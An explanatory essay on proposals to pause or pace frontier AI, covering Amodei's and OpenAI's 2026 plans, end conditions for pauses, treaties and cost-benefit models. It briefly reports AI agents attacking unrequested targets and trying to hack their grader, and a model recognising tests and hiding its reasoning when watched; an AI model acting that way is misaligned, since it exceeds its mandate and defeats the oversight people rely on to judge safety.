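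People use the word "pacing" for very different proposals. Lifland and colleagues, whose definition allows a full stop, would pace American companies through rules on how they allocate their computing power, and would move from national to international pacing as early as possible. They also consider a regime based on each company's level of risk. It would reward companies for agreeing to use AI algorithms that are safer but ten times less efficient, and for advancing when they had a strong argument that it was safe. They think it would be ideal if governments ran it well. But assessing risk requires judgement, so a malicious or incompetent government could do more damage with this regime than with rules on computing power.

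In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing AI development without fully stopping it. He gave two reasons. First, he wrote, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. Second, in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded their performance. Amodei granted that nobody was hurt and that the damage was minimal, but he feared that in six to twelve months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

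He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order.

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes cooperation difficult.
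3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, the evaluators would have access to offices, systems and internal risk assessments, and could publish their findings with limited exceptions for confidentiality and security. Governments might also have to relax antitrust law so that rivals could discuss safety. Amodei described checkpoints as one possible form of pacing. A model that reached a certain capability could go no further until its developer had shown that it had particular safety properties.

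Amodei had little regret about ignoring the 2023 letter. He thought a pause made little sense then because nobody would have known what to do with the time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, so studying their alignment was like learning human psychology from bacteria. Current models give researchers plenty to study, and he thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. This is a good argument about alignment research, but it leaves out half of the 2023 letter's programme. Governments could have hired model testers and set liability rules in 2023 without better models to study.

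### Amodei's five principles for legislation

On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, moved from voluntary steps to an early outline of a US law. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, notes that Democrats were due to take control of both houses of Congress in January. Amodei's five principles are:

1. Risk assessment requirements. Companies would have to assess the dangers of an advanced model before they trained it or used it internally, as well as before they released it.
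2. Testing and auditing. Government agencies or licensed outside bodies would test the models, and the government could block any that they found unsafe.
3. Embedded evaluators. Independent evaluators inside each company, with employee-like access, would judge whether its safety practices and risk controls were adequate.
4. Speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. One possible limit is a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a more capable new model to improve future models.
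5. Pacing the frontier of AI. The government could stop a company from training or deploying a model whose capabilities passed certain thresholds, unless its safety and security measures had improved to match.

Amodei's fifth principle, which InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) describes most fully, comes closest to the 2023 letter because it could halt training itself. But it lets training continue until a model passes a threshold without adequate safeguards, while the letter and PauseAI's plan would stop training first and let it resume once developers can show that it is safe.

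The outline is meant to be a minimum. States could pass stricter laws in most areas, and a company that followed the federal rules would remain liable for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care. Amodei also proposed tighter controls on China so that American companies could be more careful. He wants to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and cut off its remote access to data centres. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) lists three bills he asked Congress to pass for this purpose: the Match Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chips Security Act.

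Mowshowitz agreed about state law and liability, but he doubted that the first three principles would constrain an unwilling company. He pointed out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a company could satisfy a risk assessment rule with a document written for the purpose. His example was Anthropic itself, which wrote one safety framework to comply with California's law and kept another as its own policy. He also thought that companies had in practice given their evaluators less than employee-like access, partly to protect trade secrets. The major companies already test their models before release, so a testing law adds little unless failing has consequences. The power to block a model does provide a consequence, so the law's value would depend on what counts as failing.

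Nobody can yet say for the fifth principle. Pankit Desai, head of the cybersecurity company Sequretek, noted that Amodei concedes the capability measures are still in development, according to Business Standard's *Cyber experts question Anthropic CEO Amodei's proposals for AI regulation*. Until they exist, Desai argued, no one can enforce a rule that blocks models above a threshold. He also suspected that American companies wanted barriers against cheaper Chinese competitors. He may be right about the motive, but the proposal lacks these measures either way.

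The fourth principle is a compulsory wait before a new model can start building the next one. Amodei does not think that models can yet build their successors without human intervention and understanding, but he thinks they could in the near future, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Anthropic itself has so far promised to wait only 14 days.

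The 14-day figure dismayed the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who wants development to stop altogether. He had earlier compared Amodei to a driver near the Grand Canyon in thick fog who proposes to slow from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) now changed the lower speed from 50 to 85. He supposed, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of Claude would follow once recursive self-improvement took off, so six waits of 14 days would total 84 days.

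On the same assumption, the legally required wait Amodei proposes looks considerably better. Six waits of 60 to 90 days come to 12 to 18 months, roughly the lower end of the "extra year or two" he asked for in September. This is the most the rule could achieve, because researchers would keep working with the previous model during each wait, and companies could respond by making fewer, larger jumps between models.

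Mowshowitz's sharpest criticism was of Amodei's case against a pause. Amodei rejects a pause because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, because AI has great benefits, and because he believes that developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz noted that the first reason counts against a pause by the United States alone, but not against one that China joins. He asked Amodei to say plainly whether he would want an indefinite pause that included everyone who mattered. If not, Amodei's case depends entirely on the benefits and on his belief that safe development is possible, which Mowshowitz found the essay did not explain. Anyone choosing between pacing and a moratorium needs this explained, since a treaty could in principle remove the problem of rivals but could not settle whether the technology is safe.

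### OpenAI's limit on superintelligence

Also on 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, signed OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want the industry to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limit could rise as safeguards improve and human abilities grow. They would apply it even to a perfectly aligned system, one that does just what people intend, because people might lose control of a system they can no longer understand.

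This goes beyond anything in Amodei's outline, which would let developers make a model as capable as they liked if its safeguards were good enough. In a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called it "not a natural position for me" and said that the details would matter a lot. OpenAI still intends to build smarter AI, so it does not share the aim of the Statement on Superintelligence. But it said it "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gave up human control, and it asked other developers to make the same commitment.

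OpenAI's other principle, which resembles Amodei's fifth, would require developers to show at each capability threshold that they had adequate safeguards before going further. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) traces this to a 22 November essay by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who wanted companies to agree on shared measures of progress and on the monitoring improvements required at each threshold. The first threshold would depend on monitorability, meaning whether developers can reliably track what a model is doing.

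Altman and Brockman do name a measure, which is more than Amodei could offer. They would set the thresholds with perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one small piece at a time and gives a probability to each possible next piece. If the pieces that really came next had probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N) / N).

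A model that gave every correct piece a probability of 1/20 would have a perplexity of 20, and one that gave each a probability of 1/5 would have a perplexity of 5, which is better. Perplexity takes little computation to measure and changes smoothly as models improve, so a regulator could anticipate when models would reach a threshold.

Perplexity is an odd way to compare machines with people, though. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that humans are worse at predicting the next piece of text than even a small version of GPT-3, which is clearly not superintelligent. Perplexity can rank models, but somebody would still have to decide which score corresponds to a given level of intelligence above a human's. Like a cap on training compute, a perplexity threshold would largely miss gains from post-training and from extra compute during use. The proposal would therefore depend heavily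 on the "other evaluations", which OpenAI has yet to choose.

The two companies also differ about who should be in charge. Amodei wants a law because, according to InfoCom, he argues that one company's retreat from its voluntary promises is enough to endanger the public. OpenAI asked the other leading developers for common standards, so that a company could be careful without losing ground to its rivals. Voluntary standards would be quicker to adopt than a law, but a company could also abandon them more quickly.

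| Proposal | What would stop? | Whom would it bind? | How long would it last? | What would happen meanwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training beyond GPT-4 | All AI laboratories | At least six months | Developers and experts write safety protocols; governments build oversight |
| PauseAI, from May 2023 | Training of the most powerful general systems | Developers everywhere, by treaty | Until developers can guarantee safety | An international agency oversees AI |
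| Stop AI, from 2024 | Development of AGI | AGI developers | Permanently | Not specified |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, September 2025 | Frontier training and research into more efficient methods | Everyone with more than eight advanced chips, and researchers | No fixed end | Inspectors monitor the chips |
| Red lines, September 2025 | Agreed uses and behaviours of AI | States and, through them, developers and users | No fixed end | Other AI work continues |
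| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | All developers | Until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | Other AI work continues |
| Data-centre moratorium, December 2025 | Construction of new data centres | Builders in the United States | Until adequate rules are in place | Existing data centres keep running |
| Anthropic's statement and the employees' letter, June and July 2026 | Nothing outright; development could slow | Frontier developers | No fixed term | Governments and companies prepare the means to slow down |
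| Amodei, September 2026 | Unchecked growth in capabilities | Anthropic first, then other companies in democracies, then other states if possible | As long as safety work needs to keep up | Evaluators check companies; researchers work on alignment |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Models that fail tests or outrun their safeguards; immediate use of new models to improve later ones | Frontier developers in the United States | 60 to 90 days for each new model; otherwise until safeguards catch up | Testing, auditing and security work |
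| OpenAI, November 2026 | Progress past each threshold without adequate safeguards, and superintelligence too far beyond people | Leading developers, by common standards | Until safeguards improve; the upper limit rises over time | Developers improve monitoring and publish shared measures |

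## What is a pause meant to achieve, and what would end it?

Most proposals describe what should stop in more detail than the conditions for resuming. One reason is that supporters want a pause for different purposes, and a halt that serves one purpose may do nothing for another. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, distinguishes three abilities that safe development needs: building more capable systems safely, judging how dangerous a given step would be, and holding development back when safety requires it. A pause uses only the third ability, and stopping training does not by itself improve the other two.

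### Six purposes

The most familiar purpose of a pause is to give safety researchers time. If training stops, they can finish studying a model before a stronger one overtakes it. In 2023 a writer for the blog Planned Obsolescence called the period just after GPT-4's release "an obvious golden age for alignment work", because researchers finally had models good enough for useful experiments. The writer expected a lot of progress if researchers had five years. They would have to spend that time learning to detect deception and to change a model's behaviour reliably.

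The benefit of a pause depends heavily on how much safety research gets done during it. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan describes a scenario where development at full speed has a 75% probability of ending in catastrophe. A 12-month pause with safety research at its usual level lowers this to 40%. If the laboratory also gives safety researchers the computing power that training would have used, the probability falls to about 15%. The 75% and 40% figures are judgments that Gan took from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk, so nobody can calculate how long a pause would need to last.

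Giving governments time to write regulation and hire people to enforce it is a more modest aim and much easier to check. Scott Alexander calls this a "regulatory pause" in *Pause For Thought*, his Astral Codex Ten summary of a 2023 debate. In the version he credits to David Manheim, governments would halt frontier training until they had set up an agency like the US Food and Drug Administration, which would examine frontier models closely and approve small ones with little scrutiny. Legislators can pass a law while companies train, but a halt spares them from writing rules for models that are already out of date. Governments would have to choose tests, hire people who can run them, and give the agency power to refuse approval. Anyone can see whether an agency has opened, though not whether it is any good. A commenter on Aaronson's blog suggested 18 months, which would give the government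 time to write sensible rules and a deadline that forced it to finish them.

A pause would also give society time to adapt, but stopping training would help only partly, because companies would keep putting existing models to new uses. Today's models alone could transform science, medicine and the economy, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026). Employers and schools would at least be adapting to a known set of abilities. Finke suggests that each state could draw up contingency plans for disruption such as sudden job losses, and submit a report in an agreed format. The report would show that officials had made plans, but it would be weak evidence that people who lose their jobs can find others. Adaptation has no obvious end point, so a pause for this purpose could last as long as anyone felt unready.

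Some supporters mainly want to end the race between developers. If all the leading ones stop, none of them falls behind by being careful. But a pause achieves this aim only if companies choose not to race once it ends, and they can start again that day unless they have used the time to agree on common standards and ways to check one another. The writer for Planned Obsolescence feared that the 2023 letter would make things worse, because perhaps only OpenAI could have trained anything beyond GPT-4 within six months. Its rivals would have spent those months catching up, and OpenAI might then have attempted an even larger training run to regain its lead.

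Mowshowitz valued the 2023 proposal chiefly as practice in coordination. Similarly, when ARC, an outside evaluation group, tested GPT-4 before its release, he called it a dress rehearsal for tests that would one day matter. A practice pause requires companies to announce a halt, let outsiders confirm it, and restart when they said they would. It can be short, and success is easy to see. Restarting on time matters because a company stuck in one pause will be slow to join the next.

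The only purpose a halt achieves directly is preventing superintelligence altogether, and only for as long as the halt lasts. This purpose does not require any research or legislation to be finished in the meantime, so the halt has no point of completion. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (Matthew Barnett, 2023) cites a calculation by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that a delay of over ten million years could be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point.

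The purpose of a pause therefore largely determines what should end it. Someone who wants a pause as practice should ask for a fixed end date, and someone who wants a regulator should ask for the pause to last until the regulator is working. Someone who never wants superintelligence has no reason to propose an end. The 2023 letter pursued several of these aims with a single minimum term of six months, which suited practice but almost none of the other aims.

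### When would it be safe to resume?

In *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, Aaronson asked the letter's signatories when they would ever know that it was safe to resume, "or at least that the risks of pausing exceeded the risks of scaling". The second question is easier to answer, because it requires comparing risks rather than proving safety. He also asked why the reasoning behind a pause would not apply forever.

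Barnett estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would impose legal restrictions that delay advanced AI by more than ten years and have no predictable end. Governments could write an indefinite ban into law, extend a pause intended to be short, or regulate so strictly that nobody could build such systems. Researchers soon lifted their 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA, but many countries turned moratoria on human cloning into lasting bans.

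A fixed date doesn't answer Aaronson's question, since training resumes on that date whether or not it is safe. Its advantage is that nobody can dispute whether the date has arrived. Finke points out that developers who expect the limits to lapse can spend the pause preparing for a burst of training afterwards. They would also have more and better chips by then. This build-up of unused chips and methods, known as a compute overhang, could allow a sudden jump in capability.

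Setting an end date also does less to prevent a permanent pause than it seems to. Barnett argues that governments that foresee a sudden jump will hesitate to lift the pause, and that the jump will grow as they wait. He cites Germany's moratorium on nuclear energy after the 2011 Fukushima accident. The government intended it to last three months, but it became part of the phase-out of all the country's nuclear plants.

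The most direct answer to Aaronson is to end the pause when AI systems meet a safety standard. The 2023 letter called for systems to be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt" but did not explain how anyone would establish this. Aaronson credited Yudkowsky's camp with a coherent answer, which is to resume when people understand AI systems well enough to explain mathematically why the systems won't do anything bad. Barnett doubts that anyone could meet such a standard within decades, because the systems people fear most are those that would hide their intentions even under close examination.

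Developers could meet a looser standard sooner, but the evidence that they have met it is unreliable. Finke describes a trial in which testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model give harmful answers. None succeeded on all ten test questions, but when the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. More recently, according to 80,000 Hours, safety testers found that OpenAI's Astra model detected about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading. The testers told OpenAI that they could not say whether Astra was safe. OpenAI released it anyway, which the letter's standard would not have allowed.

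The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence instead requires scientific consensus and public support. This leaves experts to answer Aaronson's question. Finke considers having a council of experts estimate the likelihood of human extinction over, say, the next 25 years, with and without an agreement. This is the comparison in the easier version of Aaronson's question. But governments might give unemployment more weight than the council did, or be less cautious, and would then resent being bound by its verdict. Finke expects a survey of American and Chinese experts today to produce many contradictory answers and no clear majority.

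Requiring public support as well gives the public a veto over ending the prohibition. Voters worried about their jobs could keep it in place after scientists were satisfied, which is one of the ways Barnett expects a pause to outlive its purpose. Nora Belrose, whom Alexander quotes, predicted that lifting a pause would become a culture war "almost totally divorced from the actual state of safety research". Whether this is a defect depends on what the pause is for. If it is meant to let a society decide what it is willing to live with, the public is entitled to refuse for reasons that have nothing to do with alignment.

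Requiring a regulator's approval breaks Aaronson's question into smaller ones, because officials judge one model at a time and nobody has to declare AI as a whole safe. The officials would probably err by blocking too much. Alexander argues that regulators usually do prevent bad things, along with a great many good ones. Building a nuclear plant is legal in the United States, but Barnett notes that the country's nuclear capacity has hardly grown since 1990. Alexander finds the prospect of regulating AI this way depressing if the worst it can do is produce more spam, but perhaps acceptable if it might destroy the world. Approval can also protect too little, if a model fools its examiners or causes a disaster while they are examining it.

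Anthropic's six-week delay has both an end date and a standard to meet. UA.News reports that the company had decided it needed more safety and alignment than it then had before training its next generation of models. Anthropic itself judges whether it has met that standard, which avoids a permanent pause but gives outsiders little reason to trust the decision to resume.

There are some good replies to the fear that a pause would become permanent. After the 2023 debate, Manheim accepted that restrictions could delay advanced AI by a decade, but he did not believe that governments would keep a policy indefinitely once everyone agreed it was irrelevant. His argument depends on everyone reaching that agreement. Alexander thought any pause would be temporary because training would eventually need so little computing power that it could be done on a laptop. But he added that people a century ago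 would not have believed California could effectively ban building houses.

Barnett worried that law could make a pause permanent, but markets might do so too. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that AI progress depends on the momentum of investment, and that a pause would probably bring an "AI winter" that would be hard to end. A government that repealed a ban couldn't order investors to return. If this is right, even a short pause with a firm end date could last much longer than anyone intended. But this is a guess about how investors would react, and the halts of a few weeks at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 were too short and too partial to test it.

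### Ending an international agreement

Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* is one of the few works mainly about the end of a pause. It assumes that the NATO countries and China have agreed to cap training compute and that none of them can switch off another's chips, so the main reason to comply is reputation. The signatories might be trying to prevent different things: AI systems escaping control, the failure of nuclear deterrence, engineered pandemics, or mass unemployment. They would have to agree on what the cap was for before they could agree that it had achieved its purpose.

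Earlier treaties offer little guidance on when to end a pause. Finke examined agreements on nuclear arms, warships, biological weapons, climate and the ozone layer, and found that none specifies criteria for ending the agreement once it has succeeded. They mostly deal with members that want to leave before then.

Finke grades seven kinds of condition for relaxing a cap against four ranked criteria. The first is accuracy, which means that the condition tracks the real level of risk, even when companies or campaigners try to manipulate it. The second is sovereignty, which means that a state keeps a plausible way out. The third is verifiability, which means that everyone can tell when the condition has been met. The fourth is precedent, which means that similar conditions have worked before.

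| Condition for relaxing the cap | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
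| Conditions to be specified later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

The grades are one author's judgment, and some look generous. Medium accuracy seems too high a grade for the condition that no incidents occur, because a quiet period under a cap is weak evidence about models trained above it. As Finke notes, someone who wanted the cap to stay could also cause incidents on purpose. The broad pattern is more convincing. Conditions that track the danger well are hard to verify and have hardly any precedent, while a fixed end date is easy to verify but doesn't depend on the danger.

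Finke recommends postponing the choice. The cap would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic social change. Finke bases this on the Vienna Convention of 1985, whose members committed to research on the ozone layer and agreed binding limits two years later. Because AI moves faster, Finke would impose the limits from the start and leave only the conditions for relaxing them until later. If the parties could not agree on conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

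This is sensible given how little anyone knows now, but it gives a lot of power to whichever state most wants to resume. That state could reject every proposed condition and wait for the cap to expire. Finke suggests that the consent of a chosen group of signatories could be enough. This would help only if the group excluded that state, and China and the United States would surely both insist on being in it.

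A signatory could also leave early, on four months' notice, if extraordinary events required it. Finke has in mind a country outside the agreement that suddenly acquires enough chips to match the leaders. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre took about four months, so the notice period should let signatories respond in time. If there were no such outsider, Finke would leave the clause out, because states dispute whether withdrawals are legitimate. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and many members still do not recognise that withdrawal. Finke does not try to settle what signatories should do about a disputed departure from an AI agreement.

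A country that cheats gives no notice. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. At first the follower would need 12 months to catch up with the halted leader, partly because it learns by copying and has less to copy as the gap closes. But both countries keep accumulating computing power during the pause, so after two years the follower could catch up in under six months. The leader then has less time to discover the cheating and respond, so deterring it takes more monitoring. In Gan's example, the necessary monitoring costs more than the pause is worth after month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring moves that point to month 31.8, well short of Finke's five years or the five-year pause in the AI Futures Project's Plan A.

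These dates rest on assumed national payoffs and on computing power that doubles every six months. Governments could gain time by switching chip production to the inference-only designs proposed in October 2026. The designers estimate that a pause could then hold for a decade or more, though some of them write in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* that this depends on how quickly training becomes more efficient. Governments would still have to decide when to lift the pause.

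### Pause now or later?

Any pause uses up time, so its supporters want it to come when it would do the most good. Alexander calls the case for delaying it the "surgical pause". Safety researchers learn more from advanced models, so the months just before dangerous AI are the most valuable to them. If the West were about to build such a system and China were two years behind, the West could pause for slightly less than two years and still build it first. An earlier pause would use up some of that lead while researchers had only weaker models to study.

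Gan's *Risk Ceilings* model points the other way. It values a month of delay as

v = mA − w,

where m is the safety knowledge gained in that month, A is the danger still ahead, and w is the danger of running the current model for the month. Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard H, which corresponds to a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H), so a 75% probability means H ≈ 1.386. At the start of the scenario, a month of delay saves 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002 ≈ 0.117. Later months are worth less, and by month 15.9 of an 18-month development period a pause does harm. By then the current model is itself dangerous, and little development remains for new knowledge to make safer.

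Gan also tested the surgical argument by letting safety research triple in productivity as models improved. The best time for a 12-month pause was still the beginning. A long wait, until about month nine, was better only when half of the early knowledge also lost its value, and even then it reduced the probability of catastrophe only from 30% to 27%.

Gan's result supports an early pause less than it seems to, because Gan starts counting time when AI can fully automate software engineering. It is a reason to pause at the start of that period rather than near the end, but it does not show that anyone should have paused in 2023. Models were then too weak to teach researchers much, as Amodei argues.

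Waiting to pause also requires someone to recognise the right moment. Planned Obsolescence argues that the most important pause comes when the next model could make humans obsolete, and that it should last as long as alignment research needs. Ideally, developers would approach that point in many small steps, making models slightly bigger and stopping to test them each time. But it is harder to tell how close that point is when models can recognise tests. Alexander adds that the West may not know how large its lead is either, and that supporters of a surgical pause advise caution about both uncertainties. In practice, this means pausing earlier and for less time than would be ideal.

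By December 2026 the AI Futures Project wanted a pause to begin at once. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls for pausing AI research and development to buy time and show China that the United States is serious, then making a determined effort to negotiate an international slowdown. Development would resume only if the talks failed and China's government seemed set on racing regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing to China. Outsiders could see whether there was a deal, but they might argue for months about whether the talks had failed.

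Lifland and Amodei disagree most about how long it would take to make AI safe. An American lead over China might cover much of the extra year or two that Amodei wants, but Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than any lead the United States has. If he is right, saving the lead for the right moment does not solve the problem, and the best reason to pause early is to give negotiators time to reach a deal.

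## Could a pause do more harm than good?

A pause could do harm even if every frontier developer in the world joined it and kept to it. People would keep dying of diseases that advanced AI might have cured, and chips and methods left unused during the pause would allow a sudden jump in capabilities once training resumed. If only the careful developers paused, the careless ones might take the lead.

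### The price of a year's delay

About 170,000 people die every day. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that anyone who wants to delay AI has to count these deaths, because superintelligence might cure the diseases and even reverse the ageing behind most of them. He compares building it to heart surgery. The operation may kill the patient, but so will the disease, so waiting for a better surgeon makes sense only up to a point.

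How long depends on what the wait achieves. Let p be the probability that AI kills everyone if developers go ahead now, and suppose a year's pause reduces it by Δ. Let d be the share of people who die during that year and whom AI would have saved. If developers go ahead, the expected share of survivors is 1 − p. If they wait, it is (1 − d)(1 − p + Δ). Waiting saves more people when

Δ > d(1 − p) / (1 − d).

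When the risk is low, this condition is close to Δ > d. A year's pause is then worth it if it cuts the chance of catastrophe by more than the share of people who die during that year.

At 170,000 a day, about 62 million people die each year, or 0.75% of the world's population. We can assume, very generously, that AI would prevent all these deaths from the day it arrived. If p is 10%, a year's pause then has to cut the risk by 0.68 percentage points to be worthwhile. Safety researchers would have to remove about 7% of the danger in that year, which does not seem a lot to ask. At higher levels of risk, an even smaller reduction is enough, because many of the people an early launch saved from disease would die in the catastrophe instead. In Gan's scenario, a year's pause lowers the risk from 75% to 40%, which is far more than needed. But someone who puts the risk at 0.5% should reject the pause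 even if it would make AI perfectly safe.

Bostrom's own model is less favourable to waiting. He counts years of life, and assumes that the average person has 40 left today but would have 1,400 after a successful launch, when everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. The best time to launch is then

t* = (1/r) ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

where p₀ is the risk of launching today, r is the rate at which safety research reduces that risk, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after launch. If p₀ is 20% and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year (r ≈ 0.105), the best wait is about eight months. It rises to 9.4 years if p₀ is 50%, and falls to nothing if p₀ is 1%. Very fast research shortens the wait because it finishes the job soon, and very slow research shortens it because there is little to wait for.

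The eight-month figure depends heavily on the annual death rate, m₀, which Bostrom sets at 1/40, or 2.5%. That is over three times the real rate. He needs it because his model keeps the death rate constant, and a constant 2.5% gives people 40 more years on average. But real death rates start low and climb steeply with age, and the harm from a short pause depends on deaths in the next few years. Putting the real rate of 0.75% into the same formula extends the wait from eight months to more than 11 years. The correct wait is probably a little shorter, since today's population will die faster as it ages, but eight months looks much too short even if one accepts the rest of the model.

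The benefits of AI may also be smaller than Bostrom assumes. If AI prevented only one death in ten, a pause would have to cut the risk by only about a tenth as much to be worthwhile. Unless AI also reversed ageing, most of the people it saved would be old and have few years left, whereas a catastrophe would kill children too. When Bostrom compares launching at once with never launching, an immediate launch raises life expectancy at any risk below 97% if survivors can expect another 1,400 years, but only below 33% if they can expect another 60.

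Bostrom supports a pause in some circumstances. He expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI becomes possible, when researchers can study the real system. In his models, the best course in many settings is to hurry to that point and then wait months or a few years before full deployment, much like the surgical pause that Alexander describes. He also grants that a medical breakthrough without AGI would reduce the harm of waiting. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, it might make sense to launch AGI in 50 years. This is a good reason for a pause to exempt narrow medical AI, as several of the proposals do.

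### If future generations count

Bostrom's 2026 paper deliberately leaves out future generations. Including them makes a pause much easier to justify, because a catastrophe would prevent them from existing, while a year's delay would only postpone the benefits by a year. In his earlier calculation, which did count them, cutting the risk by one percentage point could justify over ten million years of delay, so a cut of a ten-millionth of a percentage point could justify a one-year pause.

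On this longer view, the main danger of waiting is that something else might destroy humanity in the meantime. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs this danger against the one-time risk of launching AGI. Waiting is worthwhile as long as safety research reduces the launch risk by more than the delay adds in other risks. Even so, Binder was surprised how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Selfish people who valued their own survival should accept even more risk.

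The table applies the approximate rule for a low starting risk. The 0.1% in the third row is an invented figure.

| Who counts, and what else is true | Loss from a year's wait | Cut in risk that justifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Existing people; AI would prevent every death | 0.75% of lives | 0.75 points |
| Existing people; AI would prevent one death in ten | 0.075% of lives | 0.075 points |
| All generations; other dangers have a 0.1% chance each year of ending humanity | 0.1% of the future | 0.1 points |
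| All generations; Bostrom's earlier calculation | Almost nothing | Under 0.0000001 points |

A permanent pause, however, would deprive all future generations of AI's benefits, so concern for them does not favour every pause. Suppose a pause had a 2% chance of becoming permanent, and humanity without advanced AI would lose half of its future's potential value. The pause would then have to cut the risk by one percentage point to break even. People who care most about the distant future can therefore not worry much about a ten-year delay and still fear the indefinite one that Barnett describes.

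Häggström has long admired Bostrom's work but found Bostrom's 2026 paper reckless. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that the paper leaves out future people and counts well-being while largely ignoring what people want. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He thinks developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before building superintelligence, and notes that Bostrom never mentions consent.

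Replying to similar criticism in the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that he would not argue that counting only existing people is the correct view. He thinks it may be part of a better view, and that analysing the trade-off is separate from deciding who should make the choice. One commenter objected that the same reasoning would have told earlier generations to gamble everything on a tiny chance of immortality. Another answered that most people do care mainly about the living, and cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which participants, when asked directly, did not find human extinction uniquely bad. The view is common enough to deserve a calculation, but Häggström is right that calculating what a launch might do for people is not the same as getting their consent.

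### Wealth, and the danger of standing still

A delay also costs money. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk of extinction would be worth accepting for faster economic growth. In his simplest model, society chooses how many years T to run a powerful AI. Each year raises consumption at a rate g but carries a risk δ of ending humanity, so the chance of surviving is e^(−δT). Society should keep going until

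v(c) = g/δ,

where v(c) is the value people place on a year of life, divided by what they consume in a year. Jones puts the value of a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and consumption at about $40,000, so v is roughly 6 today. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and gain less from each extra purchase.

Suppose that AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year at a 1% yearly risk of extinction. Society should then run the AI until v reaches 10. Under the logarithmic utility that Jones uses, in which every doubling of consumption adds the same satisfaction, that takes 40 years, and people end up 55 times richer after accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If extra consumption loses value faster than that, as in another standard assumption, society should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk. If the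 yearly risk is 2%, g/δ is only 5, below v's current value of 6, so society should shut the AI down at once under either assumption.

Jones acknowledges that he made up the two risk figures. In his model, the difference between a yearly risk of 1% and one of 2% decides whether to use AI for 40 years or not at all, and nobody can tell those risks apart. The model recommends caution when extra consumption loses value quickly, but Jones finds an important exception. If AI also makes people live longer, much larger risks can be worth taking, because extra years of life lose their appeal more slowly than extra possessions. The strongest argument against delay is therefore medical progress rather than economic growth.

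In Jones's simple model the danger never falls, so pausing and resuming later gains nothing. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* (Tom Houlden, 2024) extends the model to include pauses. Houlden corrected an error in the code in August 2025, and the new results include cases in which some pause is best.

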